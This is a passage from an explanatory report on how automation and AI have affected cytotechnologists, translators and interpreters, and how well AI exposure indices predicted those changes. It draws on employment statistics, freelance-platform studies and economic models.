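Cytotechnologists, who are laboratory professionals rather than doctors, screen each smear, clear the normal ones and pass suspicious ones to a pathologist. American rules let each person screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Smears were the "bread and butter" of their laboratories for over 60 years, according to MLO's *Emerging education program assists cytotechnologists in a changing landscape* (2016). Three changes then reduced the work.

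The first was faster reading. In the 1990s, companies developed machines that could examine smears automatically. *How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006) describes how laboratories used two of them. FocalPoint, originally called AutoPap, ranked slides by how likely they were to be abnormal. At Kaiser, a large health system in California, it cleared about 20 percent of slides, which were stored without anyone looking at them. The United States permitted up to 25 percent, while many European laboratories went as high as 50.

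The machine read cell samples autonomously at least 12 years before the FDA approved the eye-screening program IDx-DR. It did not cause an outcry about jobs. Cytotechnologists were scarce at the time, and Kaiser's laboratory director, Gene Pawlick, called the machine "a godsend".

The other machine, the ThinPrep Imaging System, directed the reader to the 22 most interesting areas of each slide, so a person still looked at every slide. With it, a laboratory in Kentucky increased its detection of serious abnormalities by 36 percent but saw no large gain in productivity. David Wilbur's laboratory in Boston had high-risk patients, so it rescreened many slides by hand, which used up some of the time the machine saved.

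Women also began to need fewer smears, for a reason unrelated to software. American guidelines once recommended a smear every year but now recommend one every three years for many women, because cervical cancer usually develops slowly. If every woman made that switch, the number of smears would fall by two thirds.

The third change was a replacement test. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, and a machine can detect the virus's genetic material in a cervical sample. A woman without the virus has a very low risk of cancer in the next few years, so nobody needs to search her cells for abnormalities. If the laboratory tests for HPV first, cytotechnologists read smears only from women who have the virus.

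The effects differ greatly in size. Suppose 1,000 women have yearly smears, and 10 percent of women carry the virus.

| Screening method | Slides people read each year | Screening needed to restore the original work |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly smears, all read by people | 1,000 | Same as before |
| Software clears 20 percent | 800 | 1.25 times as much |
| A smear every three years | 333 | 3 times as much |
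| HPV test first, every year | 100 | 10 times as much |
| HPV test first, every three years | 33 | 30 times as much |

A laboratory might find 25 percent more smears to read by taking work from competitors or reaching women who had missed their screening. No plausible growth in screening could make up for the work lost to the HPV test. The last row could fall a little further if software also read the remaining slides, but the software would clear a smaller share of them, because slides from women with the virus are more often abnormal.

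### What happened to the screeners

The profession had some warning. The American Society of Cytopathology's *Statement to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee* (2018) dates the Society's concern about a shrinking workforce to November 2001, when cervical screening recommendations were changing and laboratories were starting to use HPV tests.

Everyone who screens smears in the United States must take an annual proficiency test. The American Society of Cytopathology reports that the number of cytotechnologists taking it fell by about 50 percent between 2005 and 2018. Fewer than 100 people qualified in 2016, down 60 percent from 2005.

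Replacing smears with HPV testing can explain only a small part of that fall. In early 2016 MLO still described the FDA's approval of HPV as a stand-alone screening test as recent. Before that approval, laboratories could use the HPV test alongside the smear, as Kaiser did for women aged 30 and over, but somebody still had to read the smear. The HPV test probably reduced cytotechnologists' work more in those years by making doctors comfortable with longer gaps between smears. Faster reading also contributed, but a tool that clears a fifth of slides could not have halved the occupation by itself.

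Falling supply also contributed. Of the roughly 10,450 cytotechnologists certified since 1970, 43 percent had qualified by 1980 and were old enough to retire in 2018. Although the occupation had halved, the country still had about 500 vacancies that year because retirements and small graduating classes had cut the number of workers faster than demand fell.

Most US schools for cytotechnologists that closed did so before longer screening intervals and HPV testing had their full effect. The country once had 147 of these schools and had 24 in 2018. The Society says that the number fell by 45 percent after 2005, which implies that about 44 schools were open that year and that more than 80 percent of the closures came earlier. The remaining schools had classes of two or three students and filled about 60 percent of their places.

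In Britain, the replacement test had a more direct effect. In *Change for Cytology*, an editorial in The Biomedical Scientist, Sarah May of the Institute of Biomedical Science says the move to HPV testing would cut the number of laboratories that screen cervical smears by around 80 percent and reduce staff correspondingly. Jobs might not fall by exactly the same proportion, since the remaining laboratories could be larger. Still, a health service needs far fewer readers if it reads smears only from women with the virus, and May describes people grieving for a profession that was about to disappear. She also complains that planners did not recognize how useful these workers could be elsewhere in an understaffed health service.

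### Why the pathologists kept their work

Some cytotechnologists moved into other work. According to the American Society of Cytopathology, they began to check during biopsies whether the doctor had collected enough cells, look for microorganisms in tissue, and manage laboratories. MLO reports that many laboratories were getting more samples from needle biopsies and body fluids, which take longer to examine than smears. These tasks overlap with pathologists' work, and practice leaders in the College of American Pathologists' 2024 survey named cytotechnologists among the groups encroaching on it.

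There was less new work than the amount lost. Screening had employed thousands of people because laboratories had to examine huge numbers of healthy women's cells to find a few abnormal ones. Once a machine could identify most of the healthy women from a virus test, that work disappeared, even though smears were as hard to read as before. Even an accurate forecast of how well software would read smears would have missed this change, which was the most damaging.

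Pathologists were better placed because the positive cases still came to them. A woman with HPV and abnormal cells may need a biopsy, and a pathologist has to decide whether the tissue contains cancer. The HPV test doesn't remove this bottleneck, and may even lead to more biopsies by finding more disease, just as eye screening can lead to extra referrals. HPV vaccination could eventually reduce those cases too, but cervical biopsies are a small part of a profession that also diagnoses cancers of the breast, bowel, skin and every other organ.

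One part of radiology could lose work to a replacement test in the same way. If a blood test could rule out breast cancer as reliably as a mammogram, radiologists who read only screening mammograms would lose most of their work, whether or not AI learned to read the images on its own.

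## Why has demand for translators weakened?

Translators are losing work to software that does the same task they do, whereas cytotechnologists lost it to a different test and to longer gaps between smears. Cheaper translation has created huge new demand, as the Jevons effect requires. But most buyers can use a machine translation without paying anyone to check it, so very little of the extra text reaches a human translator.

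### American jobs since 2002

According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of American translators and interpreters rose steeply until about 2010, then very slowly as Google Translate spread. Their share of all US employment is now almost 20 percent below its peak.

Official employee counts broadly match this account, but not all of its timing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 18,600 translators and interpreters in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, 33,680 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and 47,950 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. WageDex's *Interpreters and Translators Salary* lists the Bureau's figures from 2015 onwards.

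| Period | Employees at start | Employees at end | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2007 | 18,600 | 33,680 | about +13% |
| 2007–2011 | 33,680 | 47,950 | +9% |
| 2011–2015 | 47,950 | 49,650 | +1% |
| 2015–2019 | 49,650 | 58,870 | +4% |
| 2019–2021 | 58,870 | 52,170 | −6% |
| 2021–2025 | 52,170 | 52,060 | 0% |

Employment growth almost stopped after 2011, soon after Google released Translate as a phone app. It picked up again after 2015, even though Google switched to much more accurate translation software in 2016. Then the number of employees fell by 11 percent in two years and has hardly changed since.

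ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have caused that decline. The pandemic probably caused some of it by closing schools and cancelling conferences, where many interpreters work. Some may also be sampling error, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives its 2020 estimate a standard error of 4.3 percent.

The losses since ChatGPT are among the self-employed, whom these counts leave out. A broader estimate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which includes them, was 78,300 jobs for 2023, 32 percent of them self-employed, according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. For 2025, the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 jobs and 28 percent. The number of self-employed people therefore fell by 17 percent, from about 25,100 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. Data USA's *Interpreters and translators* shows no change in the total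 between 2023 and 2024, but its margin of error of 12 percentage points could easily hide a fall of this size.

Translators' and interpreters' pay has also fallen, by roughly 7 percent in real terms between 2019 and 2025. The median employee earned $60,170 in 2025, 16 percent more than in 2019, according to WageDex, but consumer prices rose by about a quarter. Pay in the median occupation rose by 24.5 percent over the same period.

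The Financial Times reports that translators' typical pay is now consistently below the average for the whole economy. Yet the Bureau's figure for translators is 18 percent above the American median of $50,980. Both can be true if the newspaper used the mean for the whole economy, which a minority of very high earners pulls up. Even by the Bureau's measure, translators' advantage has fallen from 25 percent in 2016.

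### Translators and interpreters

All these figures combine translators with interpreters, including sign-language interpreters. Of the 51,560 employees in 2023, 10,270 worked for schools and 4,520 for hospitals, together 29 percent of the total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of these people are probably interpreters who help at parents' meetings, in classrooms or at the bedside.

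Employment may have fallen more sharply among translators than the combined total suggests. Suppose that half of the 58,870 employees in 2019 were interpreters and that their number has not changed. The loss of 6,810 jobs by 2025 would then be a fall of 23 percent among translators, compared with 12 percent across the whole group. But if most of the lost jobs were interpreting jobs that disappeared because of the pandemic, the number of employed translators may have hardly fallen. The official data don't show how the losses were divided between the two occupations.

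Interpreters have some protection because they work live, often with people who are ill, frightened or in legal trouble. The Bureau expects demand for sign-language interpreters to grow as more deaf people use video relay services, which add an interpreter to a call. AI can still make an interpreter's job worse. Thompson (2026), in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, describes employees of LanguageLine Solutions who have kept their jobs but complain of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

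### The jobs that never appeared

A tool can displace workers even while their number is growing. Suppose a growing export company would have hired ten more translators over a decade, but uses software and hires one. Nobody has lost a job, yet demand is nine translators lower than it would have been. The people harmed are mostly those who would have entered the trade, and counts of redundancies don't include them.

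To measure such a loss, researchers have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without the software. They can't extend the old trend, because few occupations keep growing by 9 percent a year. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) instead compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010 and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more.

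That pattern alone doesn't prove that the software was responsible. Businesses might turn to Google Translate because translators are leaving their city for some other reason. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, a method that isolates the part of the software's use that comes from something unrelated to the local market for translators. They added placebo tests, which repeat the analysis in cases where the software should have no effect. The negative relationship held up. An instrumental variable is valid only if it affects translators' jobs solely through the use of the software, which researchers can argue for but never fully prove.

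Frey estimates that machine translation prevented the creation of about 28,000 translator and interpreter jobs nationally between 2010 and 2023. The number of employees grew by only about 3,600 between 2011 and 2023. If the estimate is right and refers to employees, machine translation removed nearly nine tenths of the growth that would otherwise have occurred. The estimate is not unreasonably high, since it implies that employment would have grown by about 4 percent a year without machine translation, less than half the rate just before 2011.

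The total is less certain because many translators work remotely. A company in Chicago that starts using Google Translate may stop hiring a translator in rural Vermont. Vermont then loses work even though people there don't use the software much, so comparing the two places understates the loss.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also predicted that jobs for translators and interpreters, including the self-employed, would grow by 18 percent between 2016 and 2026, from 68,200 to 80,300, according to Slator. By 2025 they had grown by only 8 percent. The Bureau now expects 2 percent growth over the ten years to 2035.

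Machine translation also reduced demand for language skills in other jobs. Frey and Llanos-Paredes found that where people used it more, employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese skills grew more slowly. The effect was weaker in IT and engineering. Counting only translators therefore misses some of the lost work, such as a bilingual sales assistant answering letters from abroad.

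### Post-editing and its pay

Many agencies no longer pay people to translate from scratch. They offer freelancers only post-editing, or correcting machine translations, which they expect to be much quicker. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. The fee for a 45-minute episode would fall from $225 to $67.50, and a translator would have to finish in 30 percent of the old time to earn as much per hour.

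Another translator, who works with legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, considers careful post-editing two or three times harder than translating because he has to compare the original with the machine's version. If post-editing took him only as long as translating, half the rate would mean half the hourly pay. These are individual accounts rather than a survey, and agencies would presumably say most post-editing is faster than translating.

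Radiologists have not had this problem because Medicare's fees stay the same until officials revise them, while a translation agency can offer a freelancer a lower rate for the next job.

Post-editing also opens the trade to less skilled people, as Autor and Thompson's theory predicts when software takes over the hardest part of a job. Experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse such work, and less experienced people are replacing them. In the theory, employment can rise as pay falls, but that hasn't happened in translation, probably because many buyers then stop using post-editors too.

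Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2025), in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, think translators object less to the software than to agencies that make them work on repetitive fragments of text for low pay. They mention anecdotal reports of people leaving the industry and claims of a shortage of subtitlers. An industry can report a shortage while cutting pay, because fewer people will work at the lower rate. The shortage of radiologists is better evidence of strong demand because their pay is rising.

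Four Chinese translators describe similar changes in 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Rates for written translation were once 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters and are now commonly 150 to 200 or less. The older figure is for high-end work, so the comparison probably overstates the fall. Since 2024, agencies have cut rates in steps of 5 to 15 yuan and have stopped paying for repeated words. Clients now want translators with years of experience, but the low-paid jobs that used to give beginners that experience have mostly gone or pay very little.

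Some clients now skip human review altogether. In China, companies deliver nearly 30 percent of translation tasks by technology alone and about 40 percent by post-editing, according to an industry report cited in a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing (樊, 2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*). If people translate the remaining tasks, roughly 30 percent, in full, and post-editing takes half as long as translating, the same number of tasks needs half as many human hours as before (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5). By the volume condition, the number of tasks would have to double to keep translators as busy as they were.

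The translation industry's output in China fell in 2025, although the official total leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. The same talk put the number of people doing translation work at 6.87 million, still growing by 0.9 percent a year. As in the United States, demand appears to have weakened less when measured by headcount than by rates.

### Why more translation did not mean more translators

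Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users (Colliander, 2026, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*). At 2,500 words a day each, it would take about 19 million full-time translators to handle that volume, nearly three times as many people as do translation work in China. Most of these words are in messages, menus, reviews and web pages that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

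Demand for translation was therefore very responsive to price and convenience, although an exact elasticity would not be meaningful because the price fell to zero for many users. Use of translation grew more than use of any other service in this comparison, but demand for translators still weakened, so a large increase in use is not enough by itself to raise demand for specialists.

The volume condition assumes that every unit of the service still takes some of a specialist's time. In translation we also have to count how much of the text a person handles at all:

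human hours = words translated × share that people handle × hours per word

Suppose the number of words translated rises to 50 times its old level, human translators handle only 1 percent of them, and software halves the time they spend on each word. Their total hours then fall to a quarter of what they were (50 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25). The number of words would have to reach 200 times its old level to return the hours to where they started. In radiology, people still handle close to 100 percent of the work.

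A buyer decides whether to pay for a human check by comparing its price with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a translator charges $20 to check a short text, and the software makes one serious mistake in every 50 texts. If the translator would catch all of them, the check is worth buying only when a serious mistake would cost more than $1,000 (20 × 50). A hotel answering a guest's online review will skip the check, while a company writing instructions for a medicine will probably pay for it. If the software improves to one serious mistake in 200 texts, the threshold rises to $4,000, and buyers for whom a mistake would cost between $1,000 and $4,000 stop paying. Moorkens and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb, by which the level of automation should depend on a text's value, its risk and how long people will go on reading it.

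Buyers may also skip checks they need. A buyer who can't read the other language can't judge the translation, and experts told Colliander that the more natural a machine's text sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. A few expensive mistakes could persuade some of these buyers to pay for checks again.

No general rule requires customers to use a human translator. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that translators and interpreters usually don't need certification, although most states require it for work in court.

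Industry revenue is a poor guide to how translators are doing. Frey reports that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, which he calls an economic expansion. But revenue rose only 10 percent while consumer prices rose about 18 percent, so the industry shrank in real terms. The 2021 figure also equals nearly half a million dollars per American translator and interpreter, which suggests that it includes much more than their work.

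### Where people still pay for a translator

Legal work is safest where a court or public body requires a qualified human translator. Legal subject matter gives less protection by itself, since the translator whose rates fell by half handles legal texts for agencies. Two companies that want to understand a contract before a meeting may need only a rough translation, but if they later sue each other over it, they will want a translator who can justify the wording.

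Medical translation has held up better than most. Anna, who founded one of the Chinese companies in the Huxiu article, used to earn 700,000 to 800,000 yuan a year from conference interpreting for the medical and car industries. The pandemic roughly halved that. She then concentrated on medicine and now makes a steady 600,000 to 700,000. Her top rate for a full day of interpreting is 8,000 yuan, compared with 3,500 in 2017. Huxiu attributes her success to confidential and interactive meetings, where clients need someone who knows the field and can respond on the spot. This is only one company, and an article about survivors is more likely to include successful ones.

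Literary translators can lose work even when publishers keep a person involved, because a publisher can buy fewer hours, for example by asking for post-editing of a machine translation. Peng says that no regular publisher in China prints a raw machine translation. Yet a British survey by the Society of Authors, a trade body, found that 36 percent of translators had lost work because of AI, according to *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026).

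Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed 19 translators in early 2026 about what their work involves beyond replacing words. Several read the whole text to learn its terms and tone before they start translating. Legal and medical translators care most about consistency and literal accuracy, while those who translate advertising or literature think about the effect on the reader. People who translate software have to fit the words into the space on the screen. The participants mostly accepted the use of software in translation as long as a trained person used it and checked the result. The researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what translators do than of how many buyers will pay for it.

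Demand seems to be splitting between cheap work, which software is taking over, and a smaller premium market. Moorkens and colleagues also see a growing range of technical jobs for linguists in the industry. These jobs may replace some of the lost income, but they need different skills, and a subtitler whose rate has fallen by 70 percent may not be able to get one.

### The inflection-point model

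AI can help a group of workers for a while and then start to harm them. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026) explain this in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* with a model of freelancers who compete for the same kind of job. Better AI lowers their cost of doing a job, mainly by saving time, but it also shrinks their market because some clients start using the AI themselves.

Call the size of the market S and a worker's cost per job c. An earlier version of the paper, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, gives the mathematics. The price of a job falls as the n workers offer more jobs between them, at a rate b. Each worker then does

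(S − c) / (b(n + 1))

jobs, so the amount of work depends on the gap between market size and cost. Profit, which is income minus the cost of doing the work, rises with the square of the gap. The table follows two workers through two improvements in AI, with b equal to 1.

| Stage | Market size S | Cost c | Gap | Jobs per worker | Income per worker | Profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
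| Before AI | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Useful AI | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 2.33 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Better AI | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

The first improvement in AI cuts the cost by 1.5 and the market by only 0.5, so the workers do more jobs and make more profit. The second cuts the cost by another 0.5 but the market by 1.5, which returns both jobs and profit to their original levels. Any further improvement of this kind leaves the workers worse off than before AI. The inflection point is the level of AI at which the market begins to shrink faster than the cost falls.

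Income drops at both steps in this example, even while profit is rising, because competition passes much of the saving on to clients. A fall in freelancers' income therefore doesn't by itself show that AI has started to harm them. The number of jobs is a better sign, since in the model it rises and falls with the gap.

The model has a single turning point because Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave slowly at first and then faster. They reason that people recommend good tools to each other and that companies build special versions for particular trades. That is plausible, but the clients who care least about quality might instead all leave as soon as a free tool appears, in which case workers could lose out early and benefit from later improvements. Qiao and colleagues also assume that AI never enlarges the market, for example by helping a small exporter find foreign customers who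 later need a proper contract.

A translator's market shrinks quickly because any client can switch to the software. When the law requires a doctor to read each scan, hospitals can't replace the doctor with software, so AI can lower the radiologist's cost without shrinking the market. In the example, a cost of 2 with a market still at 10 would give a gap of 8, the best outcome. Radiologists would lose that advantage if the law changed.

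### Evidence from freelance platforms

Qiao and colleagues tested the model on a platform where people from more than 180 countries bid for short jobs. They compared translators with construction designers, whose work ChatGPT could hardly do. The data covered May to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and January to October 2023, after it. They matched people by experience, prices and ratings, which gave a sample of 2,276 translators and designers.

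Compared with the designers, translators took 9.0 percent fewer jobs after ChatGPT came out and earned 29.7 percent less. Web developers took 6.4 percent more jobs and earned 66.5 percent more. Qiao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had passed the inflection point for translation but not for web development, where it could help with parts of a project but not complete one.

The earnings estimates look too large. If web developers took 6.4 percent more jobs and earned 66.5 percent more, each job must have paid 56 percent more. One likely reason is that the study uses logarithms of earnings, and the typical freelancer earned nothing from this kind of work in about four months out of five. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers have to adjust those months, and the estimated percentage can depend heavily on how they do it. With a different statistical method, Qiao and colleagues found smaller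 effects in the same directions, with translators taking about 5 percent fewer jobs and earning 15 percent less, and web developers taking 4 percent more jobs and earning 23 percent more.

The choice of construction designers for comparison may be a bigger problem. The method behind the main estimates also shows photographers taking 24 percent more jobs after ChatGPT's release and earning nearly three times as much. ChatGPT can't have done that much for photography in a year. More likely, construction designers had a bad 2023, which would make every other group look better. In that case, translators lost more than 9 percent of their jobs, and web developers may have gained nothing.

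Other research gives some support to that suspicion. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of job posts on a leading platform, in which demand fell by 21 percent for software and web development and by 30 percent for writing after ChatGPT's release, relative to manual work. The review also describes a study by Liu and co-authors, in which the numbers of jobs and active freelancers in writing and translation both fell, but jobs fell faster, so the remaining freelancers faced more competition. The studies found that ChatGPT reduced text work, but their results conflict on web development, the model's main example of workers who benefit.

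Qiao and colleagues also examined the effects of GPT-4's release in March 2023. The model predicts that a market can go from gains to losses but not back. None of the 13 markets they studied went from losses to gains, but only three had lost work after the first release, so there was little chance to see a reversal. Four markets, including accounting and legal work, appeared to go from gains to losses, though none of those declines in jobs was significant at the 5 percent level. The results are consistent with the model, but they are a weak test of it.

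More experienced translators lost more work. Those who had done an above-average number of jobs before ChatGPT took about 14 percent fewer afterwards, compared with 4 percent fewer for the rest. They may have lost the advantage of experience, or they may have expected demand to fall and left for other work. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports a similar pattern on Upwork, where the freelancers with the best records suffered most. In copyediting, proofreading and other text-heavy work there, contracts fell by about 2 percent and monthly earnings by 5 percent within the first six to eight months.

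Those early figures probably understate the eventual loss. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, the number of new translation projects advertised on the main online marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent, according to an Oxford index that the Financial Times cites. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes any general decline in online freelancing.

Online platforms show changes in demand early because clients can stop hiring from one week to the next, but they cover an unusual part of the trade. The translators in the study by Qiao and colleagues earned an average of $112 a month from translation on the platform, so this work can't have been the main source of income for most of them. Some of the missing projects may have moved to agencies or to direct deals between clients and translators. American employees in the occupation have contracts and often interpret as well as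 translate. Their number has hardly changed since 2021, so the halving of online projects doesn't mean the occupation has halved.

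## How well do displacement models fit these occupations?

The best-known models of AI job displacement fit translators fairly well and the other three occupations poorly. Most of them score an occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do. Translators score high and have lost work. Radiologists' scores range from zero to the maximum, depending on the version, and cytotechnologists could not have foreseen the HPV test from any rating of their tasks. A simulation that includes demand helps explain why the same technology can displace many workers or hardly any.

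### How an exposure index works

An exposure index is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Researchers usually list the occupation's tasks, rate each one and average the ratings. Most take their lists from O*NET.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It counted a task as exposed if the AI could at least halve the time needed to do it without lowering the quality. In the paper's main index, a task gets one point if a chatbot alone is enough, half a point if somebody would first have to build extra software around the model, and no points otherwise.

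When they counted only what a chatbot could do by itself, human raters put interpreters and translators first among all occupations, at 76.5 percent. O*NET lists 17 tasks for them, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), so 76.5 percent means 13 tasks. Their main score of 82.4 percent implies that two more tasks needed extra software:

(13 + 0.5 × 2) / 17 = 0.824

If all 17 tasks take equally long and AI exactly halves the time for 13 of them, it saves 38 percent of a translator's hours. By the volume condition, demand for human translation would then have to grow by 62 percent to keep translators' total hours the same. The index leaves out changes in demand, so it can't show whether translators will have more work or less.

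For radiologists, the result depends almost entirely on how we count extra software. Singulariki's *Radiologists*, a page that compiles occupational data, scores them 0 for a chatbot alone, 0.5 on the main index, and 1 if tasks that need extra software count in full. A score of 0 means AI saves them no time, while a score of 1 means it halves the time for everything they do, so the number of scans would have to double to keep them busy.

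An exposure score of 1 is hard to believe for a job that includes biopsies. Eloundou and colleagues used both people and GPT-4 as raters, and they warn that the human raters might misjudge occupations they did not know well. Like Narayanan, they doubt whether a list of tasks can fully describe a job. If it can't, they write, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

### What the other indices measure

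In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated the probability that computers could take over a whole occupation. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a model to predict those labels from the dexterity, creativity and social skill each job requires. They applied the model to about 700 occupations.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, started from abilities instead of tasks. Online survey workers judged how closely ten uses of AI, such as image recognition and translation, related to 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech or keeping a steady hand. An occupation's score is then a weighted average:

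score = sum of (AI's relation to the ability × prevalence × importance) / sum of (prevalence × importance)

Prevalence and importance are O*NET's ratings of how much an occupation uses each ability. The researchers standardized the scores so that the average is about zero. They chose the word "exposure" to avoid assuming that AI would replace workers rather than help them.

The ChatGPT version of the index counts only language modelling and drops the other nine uses of AI, including image recognition and machine translation, the two most relevant to radiologists and translators. Yet the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, so the index evidently doesn't distinguish well between AI that reads X-rays and AI that writes letters. It also ranks translators 78th, behind judges (17th) and clergy (46th), who have much less reason to fear that people will use the software instead.

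The economist Michael Webb's 2020 index compares job descriptions with AI patents. An occupation scores higher if both mention the same task, such as diagnosing disease, so radiologists should look exposed. But Steele and Cruz point out that this method favours machines and scientific tools, because software built around a language model is often hard to patent. One of the two occupations the index ranks highest is wastewater treatment operator.

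The newest indices use records of what people ask chatbots to do. Steele and Cruz built theirs partly from 1.9 million queries to Anthropic's Claude in one week of August 2025. About 85 percent of the tasks in their data had no queries. They assumed that AI could do 5 percent of each task without queries and up to 80 percent of the most popular tasks, so the scores depend heavily on these assumptions. Another index, by Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), counts a task only if people use Claude for it often enough and Eloundou and colleagues had rated it feasible. The average occupation scores 0.08 out of 1 on this index.

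Microsoft's usage-based index puts radiologists at the 47th percentile of all occupations, according to Singulariki. But the index is based on chatbot records, which are a poor measure of AI in radiology because they don't include the specialized programs hospitals buy to find strokes or lung clots.

### The scores beside what happened

The table's first column of scores comes from Frey and Osborne, the second from Felten and colleagues, and the third from Eloundou and colleagues. The third column gives the share of tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, then the share when tasks exposed only with extra software are also counted in full. Some scores are for a wider group, such as all physicians, because the researchers did not rate the occupation separately.

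| Occupation | Chance of automation (2013) | Language exposure, average 0 (2023) | Tasks exposed (2023) | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.4% (all physicians) | 0.62 (other physicians) | 0% to 100% | Up 17%, 2014–2023 | Up 10–20% after inflation, 2015–2025 |
| Pathologists | 0.4% (all physicians) | 0.62 (other physicians) | — | Up 17%, 2004–2020 | Up 29%, 2011–2017 |
| Cytotechnologists | 24% or more (laboratory technologists) | −0.04 (laboratory technologists) | — | Down about 50%, 2005–2018 | — |
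| Translators and interpreters | 24% or more | 1.35 | 76% to 88% | Employees down 12%, 2019–2025 | Down about 7% after inflation, 2019–2025 |

Three years before Hinton's forecast, Frey and Osborne gave physicians and surgeons a 0.4 percent probability of automation, which looks right for radiologists. But the estimate mostly repeats their own judgement, because physicians were among the 70 occupations they had labelled by hand, in this case as not automatable. It also covers every kind of doctor, so it would look just as accurate if radiologists had vanished and surgeons had not.

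Their method did less well on writing. They gave writers and authors a 3.8 percent chance of automation because they treated creativity as an obstacle to automation. Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues gave the same occupation an exposure score of 82.5 percent. The two figures measure different things, but writing went from being rated one of the safest occupations to one of the most exposed.

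Cytotechnologists are a poor test of any of these indices, because much of their decline came before 2013 and software was not its main cause. The table also shows only an average for all laboratory technologists, and cytotechnologists are a small part of that group.

Eloundou and colleagues published their scores in March 2023, after American employment of translators had already stalled and then fallen. The index could therefore predict only the later loss of work among self-employed translators.

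An exposed occupation can therefore do badly for reasons that began before the AI in the index existed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* makes the same point about exposed jobs in general. For translators, though, an older form of the same technology was part of the earlier cause.

### What adding up tasks leaves out

These scores don't include prices, wages or the cost of installing AI, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*. They also don't account for whether employers will adopt it. Two occupations with the same score can therefore have opposite prospects if lower prices greatly increase demand for the work of only one.

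The law can also treat occupations with similar exposure scores differently. AI might halve the time needed to write a radiologist's report and a hotel's reply to a Spanish guest, but only the report needs a physician's signature before Medicare will pay. Eloundou and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 often had trouble rating tasks for which a rule or custom calls for human oversight. The scores also leave out how many people can enter an occupation.

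Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the indices rate the tasks people do now, while new technology often changes the whole process. The HPV test changed cervical screening in this way.

Gans and Goldfarb argue that indices that add or average the ratings of separate tasks overstate displacement when tasks are complements, as in their O-ring model. If perfect software took over the three tasks of the radiologist in the earlier example one at a time, a linear index would rise from 33 to 67 to 100 percent, as if each step displaced the radiologist equally. But the work would still require the radiologist after the second step, and only the third would make the radiologist unnecessary.

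A linear index rated translators as highly exposed, and they did lose work. This is consistent with Gans and Goldfarb's argument, which applies only to complements. Many buyers of translation want only a usable text, and for them the translator's other tasks, such as discussing the wording with a client, don't make the text more valuable. A linear index can work well for such jobs, but the score doesn't show which jobs they are.

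One correct result is weak evidence for an index. The five occupations that human raters scored highest on Eloundou and colleagues' main exposure index included translators, survey researchers (84.4 percent), public relations specialists (80.6) and animal scientists (77.8). Someone who picks translators after seeing them lose work will find that the index was right. A fair test has to follow all the highly exposed occupations and compare them with the rest.

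### The record in other occupations

The indices differ on which occupations are most exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared exposure scores with median wages across American occupations. The correlation was −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's index, so low-paid jobs looked most at risk. It was 0.54 for the index by Felten and colleagues and 0.42 for the one by Eloundou and colleagues, which both rate well-paid work as more exposed. A forecaster's view of whether AI threatens doctors more than cashiers could depend on which index they used.

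Steele and Cruz compared seven older indices and found little agreement among them. The newer ones agree somewhat better. Steele and Cruz's own index had a correlation of 0.89 with Massenkoff and McCrory's, but both use Claude data from the same year.

Freelance writers and translators lost work after ChatGPT's release, but the evidence from wider labour markets is mixed:

- In Denmark, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report, the economic effects of AI were smaller than 1 percent.
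- In South Korea, employment was higher in occupations that Felten and colleagues had rated as more exposed. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once researchers allowed for other differences between occupations.
- In the United States, a 2025 payroll study cited by Steele and Cruz found that employment fell by up to 13 percent among early- and mid-career workers in occupations with the most tasks that AI could fully automate.

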